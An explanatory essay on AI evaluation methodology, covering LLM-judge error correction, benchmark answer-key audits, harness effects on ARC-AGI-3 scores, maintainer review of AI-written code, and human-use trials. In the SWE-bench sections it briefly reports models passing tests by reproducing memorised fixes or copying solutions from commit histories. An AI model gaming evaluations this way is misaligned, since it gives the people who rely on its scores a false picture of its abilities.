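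With retrieved material, Opus produced an overall score of 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, even though it rejected a third of the correct answers. Those rejections lowered the score by about 6.8 points, and the wrong answers it accepted raised it by about 7.1. These errors happened to nearly cancel for this particular mix of correct and wrong answers. If most of the answers had been correct, the same error rates would have made the score far too low.

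The small judges also got the ranking wrong. The system that answered from memory was the least accurate of the six, at 4.2%. Without the key, both Qwen judges ranked it first, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of its wrong answers.

Han and colleagues' answer key depends on the records in the database, although they describe it as absolute ground truth. Six of the 755 answers are based on records with suspiciously high efficiencies, and at least some of those records probably come from cells tested under indoor light. Dropping those six questions barely changed the results. All six systems use the same small model, so the judges' error rates may be different for answers from stronger models.

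### Why one set of error rates can mislead

The judge correction would have been very inaccurate for one of these six systems. Without the key, Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that could query the database, but only 6% to 11% of those from the systems that searched text. It scored the database system at 66.4%, when the true accuracy was 52.6%.

An evaluator could try to correct the 66.4% using the judge's overall error rates, a sensitivity of 69.3% and a specificity of 88.9%. For all six systems together, this correction changes the judge's 23.0% to the true 20.4%. For the database system, it changes 66.4% to 95%, which is much further from the truth than the uncorrected score.

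Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model saves labels, but it can make a comparison of two models less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate by the answer key, but the judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was nearly useless on Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) and somewhat better on Qwen's (J = 0.38). The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind, which made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

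Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overestimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) excluded the true value.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators report sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, along with an interval for the difference in J between models. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing error rates between models, but one that includes zero does not guarantee that sharing them is safe. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were within 0.3 points of each other. The shared correction nevertheless put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

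### When several labels are defensible

These formulas all assume that each item has one correct label, but on some items reasonable people accept more than one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this indeterminacy. It argues that the usual way of checking an LLM judge, by its agreement with a single human label per item, can select the wrong judge.

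Suppose ten people must answer yes or no to whether a comment is toxic, and six answer no and four answer yes. The six may be sure it is harmless and the four sure it is toxic. Or all ten may think either answer is reasonable but, when forced to choose, six lean towards no. The votes are the same in both cases, so a majority vote labels the comment "not toxic" either way. A judge that answers "toxic" is then marked wrong, although in the second case every rater would have accepted its answer.

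Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. Raters could instead be given a "maybe" option and told to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues' statistical model separates real differences in interpretation from lapses of attention and from the effect of forcing a choice. The researchers also want evaluators to test a judge on the task it will be used for, such as choosing which comments to block or estimating what share of a system's outputs is toxic.

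Their experiment used five commercial language models to judge toxicity in Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. The judge that common validation methods selected performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that accounts for indeterminacy.

This also limits the corrections described above. A calibration set with one forced label per item measures error rates against the majority's forced choice, and prediction-powered inference adjusts the score towards that same choice. Existing datasets are hard to fix, because forced votes alone don't show which raters would have accepted both answers. Evaluators need to collect new ratings, at least for the items on which raters split.

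### Why re-checking only the disagreements biases the result

When a system and its reference disagree, an expert can determine which is right and correct the reference if it is wrong. In medicine this is called discrepant resolution, and the FDA advises companies not to compute a test's performance from the results.

In the FDA's example of 220 people, the new test and its comparator disagree on nine, and the reference standard shows that the new test is right about eight of them. If the company uses the reference standard to correct only those eight comparator results, agreement between the two tests rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. But the new test is right for only 96.4% of the people, because both tests are wrong about another seven, and the revision doesn't correct those results.

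The revised figure can never be lower than the original, since re-checking can turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. The FDA points out that even replacing the expert with a coin flip would raise the figure. In this example, flipping a coin for each of the nine people would raise agreement to about 98% on average.

The same thing would happen with the claim checker. If specialists settled only its 130 disagreements with the panel and the evaluator counted all 870 agreements as correct, its measured accuracy would be 94%, instead of the roughly 90% estimated using a sample of the agreements.

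If the expert's verdicts are reliable, re-checking disagreements still shows whether the system or the reference is right more often, but not how accurate either one is.

### Audits of benchmark answer keys

A judge that uses an answer key repeats the key's mistakes, and recent audits have found a lot of them. Many of these audits start with the items that models fail, where the system's answer differs from the key.

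SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems based on bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes tests from the project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description did not mention.

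The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 struggled with. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and the rate among the 362 problems outside the audit is unknown. Overly strict tests are probably rare there, because o3 usually passed. But tests that accept broken code would be concentrated there, and an audit of failures can't find them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. If it had instead turned the 82 failures into passes and published the new score, it would have made the error the FDA warns about.

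Reviewers could also have checked a random sample of the other 362 problems with little extra work. If they had read 60 and found no flaws, they could have been fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the 362 were flawed.

OpenAI did find another sign that some passes were undeserved. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, along with the software version that introduced it. A model that has memorised the original fix will reproduce its arbitrary details, so overly strict tests favour it over models that solve the problem in their own way. The second claim checker gained the same advantage by copying the panel's mistakes.

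OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for each task and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A parallel review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%).

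This audit was better protected against the bias, because the reviewers also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose such tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. However, both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, and OpenAI doesn't report checking a random sample of the other 445. Its estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken therefore depends on the filter having missed few broken tasks.

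*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong page, reports an audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. A full audit avoids the selection problem, but this figure does not cover tests that are too easy to pass. Some passes were also undeserved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

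Answer keys written by experts can be just as unreliable. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had contained errors. A breakdown on systems-analysis.ru lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems out of the original 350.

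The FrontierMath review covered all the difficulty tiers and did not start from one model's failures, so it is less exposed to the bias than the audit of SWE-bench Verified. But an AI reviewer can overlook an error in the key if it makes the same error itself. How well the review avoids this depends on how carefully people also checked problems the AI had not flagged. The corrections raised scores across the board and left rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcement. The higher scores are not evidence of a sound audit, since discrepant resolution would raise them too, but the similar rankings suggest that the errors had not strongly favoured particular models.

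*HLE-Verified* (2026) audits Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, and classifies errors by whether they occur in the question, the answer or the written solution. The repair depends on where the error is. If only the answer is wrong, auditors can replace it. If only the written solution is wrong, the answer may still be right and the scores may not need to change. But if the question is ambiguous or leaves out a necessary condition, no replacement answer will make it a fair test, so auditors have to rewrite or remove the question. They can also apply this classification to questions that every model passes, where comparing the models' answers with the answer key would show nothing wrong.

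## Performance under ideal conditions and skill in real use

A system can score well against a flawless reference and still work poorly for its users, because the score also depends on the test conditions. In medicine, *efficacy* is how well a treatment works under favourable conditions, for example in selected patients who take every dose. *Effectiveness* is how well it works in ordinary practice, where patients have other illnesses and miss doses.

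An AI system's *idealised performance* is what it achieves under favourable test conditions, such as complete information, many attempts or tailored tools. Its *real-world skill* is what it achieves with the users, information and constraints of its actual use. Many tests fall in between, with conditions that are favourable in some respects and unfavourable in others.

### Leaving out the hard cases

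The choice of cases is one of these conditions. A diagnostic test can perform differently in a study than in the clinic because the two have different mixes of patients, an effect doctors call *spectrum bias*. Results look best when researchers test only people with advanced disease and people in excellent health. Almost any test can tell these groups apart, but doctors need a test for patients whose symptoms are early or ambiguous.

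The mix of errors in a test set could raise the claim checker's score in the same way. Suppose the checker catches 95% of blatant errors, such as a figure that is ten times too large, and 50% of subtle ones, such as a finding credited to the wrong paper. If 80% of the false claims in the test set are blatant, it catches 86% of them. In reports where 30% of the false claims are blatant, it catches about 64%.

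Evaluators can leave out hard cases without meaning to. Some drop every item on which their annotators disagree, and those items are probably harder than average. Others lose items to technical problems. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when testing o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

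Developers can also tune a system to the cases they can see. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) discuss a competition in which 149 teams entered AI agents for industrial maintenance, with public and hidden sets of cases. In the planning track, the public and hidden rankings were fairly similar (a rank correlation of 0.69 among 20 teams, where 1 is the same order), but the average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden cases. The public score was therefore of some use for comparing teams, but it overstated how well they would do on new cases. In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive.

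### The conditions to report

A report should list six conditions next to each score, in addition to the seven fields that describe the reference. The table shows these conditions for the claim checker, with invented details, first for its developer's test and then for a newspaper that uses it.

| Condition | In the developer's test | At the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Information supplied | The whole report and the text of every cited source | One pasted paragraph |
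| Number of attempts | Five runs per claim, with the majority verdict counted | One run |
| Harness | A search tool and a prompt tuned on similar reports | The public chat window |
| Time and cost | Up to ten minutes and $2 per claim | Under a minute, on a flat subscription |
| Human help | An engineer restarts failed runs | A reporter asks follow-up questions and decides whether to believe the answer |
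| Selection of cases | Claims with a citation, on which the panel was unanimous | Whatever the reporter doubts |

The *harness* is the software around a model during a test, which gives it tools, memory and instructions. Some evaluators call it a scaffold.

Allowing more attempts can greatly raise a score. If a system solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The higher figure is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer can often find out by running the code, but a reporter with five conflicting verdicts on a claim cannot tell which one is right.

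Extra information that a test gives a system is easier to overlook. A test question may contain exactly the facts that matter, while a real user has to know which facts to mention. A forecasting system tested on past events may even find the outcome online.

### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

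| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs that differed in reasoning effort as well as harness. With maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness with it set to maximum. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting, roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness.

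An experiment with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggests why. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by OpenAI, examines the model's low scores. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

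These percentages compare the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so they are not shares of puzzles solved. The baseline for each level is the median among the people who completed it, so it describes successful players and not the average person. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

Harnesses also affect scores on coding tests. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. Both models are from 2025 and have since been superseded. Epoch AI says harnesses matter most for weaker models, but the results for Astra show that they can still greatly affect a strong model's score.

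For models with open weights, the hosting company can make an even larger difference. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6 through 15 hosting companies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, accuracy ranged from around 80% with the best hosts to below 40% with the worst. Some hosts cut answers off early or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Others refused requests because of rate limits. Epoch AI counted persistent errors of this kind as wrong answers, which it normally doesn't do when it publishes a model's score.

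Smaller differences may be noise. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature (a setting for how random a model's output is), scores on the same 198 questions ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI found the differences were not statistically significant, and a single run scoring 77% has a margin of about six points either way.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Maintainers of open-source software projects decide whether to merge a proposed change, called a pull request, into the code. They consider much more than whether it passes the project's tests, the criterion most coding benchmarks use.

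*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, compares the two standards on 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks came from METR's earlier randomised trial, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic harness, passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none good enough to merge as it stood.

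Only four of the 15 solutions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original maintainers had spent on an average task, but it calls these estimates very rough. Four cases are also too few to show that passing solutions are never mergeable, because even if half of them were, all four in a sample this size would be rejected about 6% of the time.

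METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study, in which four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

To allow for this, METR divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the benchmark's automated score was 35 points higher than the maintainers' before this adjustment and 24 points higher after it. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

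METR's adjustment is the Rogan-Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. It assumes that all the old human changes deserved to be merged and that maintainers never accept a bad one. If maintainers accepted 5% of bad changes, the 34% would adjust to 46% instead of 50%, widening the gap. The 68% comes from only 47 changes and has a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted score could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty.

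The maintainers rejected some solutions for bad style or ignoring the project's conventions, and some for breaking other code or not fixing the problem. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise after a review. METR also thinks better prompting could resolve many of the problems.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. The maintainers' scores seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but this difference was no longer significant when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their time. The study therefore gives little indication of how large the gap is for current models.

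### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

In the coding studies, the model worked alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested people using a model to make a decision. Their randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, had 1,298 participants in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, written as though they were the patient. They then chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

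Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Doctors provided the reference. Three wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at identifying conditions, where the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of success.

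The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversation transcripts, well below the 94.9%. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, though in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

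Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models proposed an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than choosing among the suggestions at random.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. On related questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, models sometimes scored above 80% on topics where participants scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and their scores on a scenario did not predict how real people did on it.

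The participants read about symptoms they did not have, and people who are ill might describe their symptoms more carefully or panic. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and newer models have since replaced the three it tested. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance. Newer models will probably do better when tested alone, but the trial gives no reason to assume that their users will improve as much.

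### Novices in a laboratory

Developers worry that models could help untrained people make biological weapons, partly because the models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores carry over to physical laboratory work. In the study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

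Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of success. After seeing how few had succeeded, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

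The clearest difference was in growing human cells. Among all participants, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The first comparison is closer to effectiveness and the second to efficacy. The second is less reliable because participants chose whether to keep attending, so the two groups were no longer strictly randomized.

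Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions, whereas novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some of the problems also came from the models, which often gave incorrect genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. People who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells.

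Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and worked on separate, partly simplified tasks, which made the test easier. But they worked alone, had only four hours of training with AI and could not use the models outside the sessions, which made it harder. All the models they used are now out of date.

### More code, but little more software in use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied AI use outside tests. They combined records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, with data on when those developers used AI tools, and compared developers who took up a tool with similar developers who had not. Commits (saved changes to code) rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% when developers also had interactive coding agents, and by 180% when they had autonomous agents as well.

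The gains were much smaller for finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

They attribute this to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means extra AI effort can hardly make up for a shortage of human effort. In a standard production function with this elasticity and equal weights, multiplying AI effort by 2.8 while human effort stays the same raises output by only 24%, and unlimited AI effort would raise it by at most 26%.

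Commits and total app usage are both imperfect measures of benefit. AI tools may split the same work into more commits, which would inflate the 180% figure. Total app usage is limited by how much time people have, so it could stay flat even if the apps got better. The developers also chose whether to adopt the tools, and matching them with similar developers may not remove every difference between the groups.

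### Easier cases, missing context and people's use

When results in use are worse than a test score, the evaluator should find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause.

The test cases may have been easier than those in actual use. To check this, the evaluator can run the system on a random sample of cases from actual use, keeping everything else the same. If the score drops to the level seen in use, a more representative test set would fix the problem. Easier cases can't explain the gap in the medical trial, because the models and the participants worked on the same ten scenarios.

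The system may also lack context that the test supplied. An evaluator can measure the effect by giving the system only what real users type. In the medical trial, missing information probably accounts for much of the drop from 94.9% to around 69%, though the models' misunderstandings also contributed. A chatbot that asked questions the way a doctor does might reduce the drop.

Finally, people may not make good use of a correct answer. The further drop in the medical trial, from around 69% to below 34.5%, happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. A more knowledgeable model would not necessarily help here, but fewer suggestions or a clearer ranking of them might.

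The laboratory trial can't separate these causes, because its tasks, its users and the information they supplied all differed from those in the benchmarks. In METR's maintainer study, maintainers reviewed the same code that the tests scored, so the gap comes mainly from the different standards of success. It is therefore more an error in the reference than a change in conditions.

A test can also understate the performance users would get. OpenAI's products keep a model's reasoning between steps, but the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did not, so its score for GPT-5.6 Sol probably understated how well the model would play in those products. Scores are also too low when the company hosting the model cuts its answers short. METR made little effort to improve its agent's harness in the 2025 study, and says the results are not an upper limit on what agents could do.

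### Which figure to report

For questions about dangerous capability, the best performance anyone can get from the system matters most. Someone who wants to misuse a model can build a better harness and try many times, and may need to succeed only once. A low score from a low-effort test would therefore be falsely reassuring. Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial as an estimate of the worst case, since users with better tools or more skill could achieve more.

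The best score an evaluator gets is a lower bound on what the system can do, though evaluators often call it an upper bound. Someone else may find a harness that does better, as OpenAI did by changing two settings. The evaluator should therefore report how much effort went into getting the best result.

The case against relying on idealised scores is that they can exaggerate danger and lead to restrictions that do little good. Before the laboratory trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. Both predictions were far too high, and the predicted advantage did not appear. However, the trial's estimate for a typical task is compatible with models more than doubling success, and newer models may help more, so loosening safeguards because of this result would be risky.

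A system's benefit is the difference between what people achieve with it and what they would achieve without it. A hospital considering a chatbot for patients would therefore learn little from the 94.9%. Bean and colleagues want developers to test such systems with human users before any deployment in healthcare.

Trials can be slow, which is a good reason to run smaller ones more often. The medical trial appeared 16 months after its data collection ended, and a company may have fixed the interface by then. This delay doesn't justify using benchmark scores instead, since in this trial they were largely uncorrelated with what users achieved.

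Evaluators who want to compare models should all use the same harness. Epoch AI recommends a standardised harness for comparisons and leading commercial products for finding out what the best systems can do. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes that outside auditors run both a company's preferred set-up and a standard one and report both numbers. ARC Prize now does this on its leaderboard. Reporting both seems best when an evaluator can't know what readers will use the score for.

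### Rewriting a headline score

After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, many outlets reported that it had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had published the comparison itself, later pointed out that the first number came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. A more accurate version would be:

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 at high reasoning effort, with OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory. In the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies, its best score was 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score measures how few actions a model needs to complete unfamiliar puzzle games, relative to people who completed them.

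The improvement between the two models in the same harness is 55 points, not 92. The new version also contains no claim about general intelligence. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of it, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

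## Combining several imperfect tests

When no single reference is reliable, evaluators often use several and see whether they agree. If the expert panel, the LLM judge and a later correction by the authors all indicate that a claim is false, it probably is. The probability depends on whether the three could have made the same mistake for the same reason.

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, three tests each give the right verdict 80% of the time, and all three agree. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or 51.2%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The probability that their shared verdict is right is 51.2 / (51.2 + 0.8), or 98.5%. If the tests always make the same errors, the second and third add no information, and the probability stays at 80%.

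Most sets of tests fall between independent errors (a correlation of 0) and identical errors (a correlation of 1). The table below assumes that all three tests use a single shared verdict on some fraction of the claims and err independently on the rest. Under this assumption, that fraction equals the correlation between any two tests' errors.

| Correlation between errors | How often all three tests agree | How often they are right when they agree |
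|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 92.5% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 86.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

When tests' errors are correlated, the tests agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A high rate of agreement is therefore not reassuring in itself. Even a correlation of 0.2 raises the chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong from 1.5% to 7.5%.

When adding a second test, a weaker one whose errors are unrelated to the first's can be more useful than a stronger one that tends to make the same errors. Suppose the first test is right 80% of the time. If the second is equally accurate but its errors correlate with the first's at 0.5, a verdict on which both agree is right 86% of the time. If the second is right only 70% of the time but errs independently, a verdict on which both agree is right 90% of the time.

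*Triangulation* means drawing a conclusion from several tests whose likely errors have different causes. The panel and the LLM judge both read the sources that a report cites, so a mistake in a source can mislead both. The report's authors may learn of the mistake another way, such as from a reader who has the original data. Their corrections are a very incomplete reference, but they can reveal errors that both the panel and the judge miss.

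### A matrix of constructs and methods

Two tests can also agree because they use the same method, even if they measure different things. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod matrix* to detect this. Researchers measure each of several constructs with each of several methods, then tabulate the correlations between all the measurements.

*Convergent validity* means that measurements of the same construct correlate strongly even when the methods differ. *Discriminant validity* means that measurements of different constructs correlate less strongly even when they share a method.

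In an invented example, an evaluator ranks 40 models on honesty and on reasoning. The evaluator measures each twice, once with multiple-choice questions and once with written answers that an LLM judge grades. The table shows the correlations between the four rankings.

| | Honesty, multiple choice | Honesty, LLM judge | Reasoning, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, LLM judge | 0.35 | | |
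| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.20 | |
| Reasoning, LLM judge | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The two honesty tests correlate at only 0.35 and the two reasoning tests at 0.40. If the tests worked well, these would be the highest correlations in the table. The highest are instead 0.70 and 0.65, between tests that share a format, so a model's rank depends more on a test's format than on what the test is meant to measure. An evaluator who had run only the multiple-choice tests might have concluded that models that reason well also tend to be honest.

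### The matrix applied to 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. These benchmarks do not combine every construct with every method, and few if any AI benchmarks have been validated this way, so there was no trusted test to compare the others with. They therefore grouped the benchmarks by what their creators say they measure, and compared how they rank the models. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models scored too similarly and four with formatting problems, which left 48.

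Correlations between safety benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing were frequently close to zero or negative. This was true for refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content, and bias. A developer could therefore make a model look more or less biased by choosing a different benchmark. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several parts that don't necessarily correlate.

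Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Benchmarks for the same construct correlated consistently, but reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Only summarisation benchmarks were distinct from the others. A new reasoning benchmark that correlates with existing ones may therefore be measuring knowledge, or something that helps with both reasoning and knowledge tasks.

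Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks also ranked the models more similarly if both used an LLM judge. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between LLM judges and all other scoring, a shared construct no longer predicted similar rankings. When they divided scoring into three formats, a shared construct did predict similar rankings, but less strongly than a shared format. Scoring format may matter because LLM judges reward the same features of an answer, such as its style, whatever they have been told to grade.

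The researchers also used the correlations to check individual benchmarks, such as BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias measure companies report for a new model.

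OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal (the tendency to refuse harmless requests), passed the same check. It correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any of the capability groups the researchers tried.

Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which can raise a model's scores on many benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* addresses this problem using results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Social scientists often use *latent factor models*, which explain many test scores by a few underlying abilities. When applied to language models, they produce one dominant factor that seems to reflect little besides model size. Larger models do better at most things, so two benchmarks can correlate without measuring the same ability.

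The thesis proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size affects its capabilities, and its capabilities affect its scores, with some measurement error. This statistical model removes the dominant factor and fits the data better than the usual factor models, by measures that penalise complexity. It also predicts scores on new benchmarks better than an approach based on *scaling laws*, which relate performance to size but ignore measurement error. Evaluators who want to show that two benchmarks measure the same ability should therefore check whether their scores still correlate among AI models of similar size.

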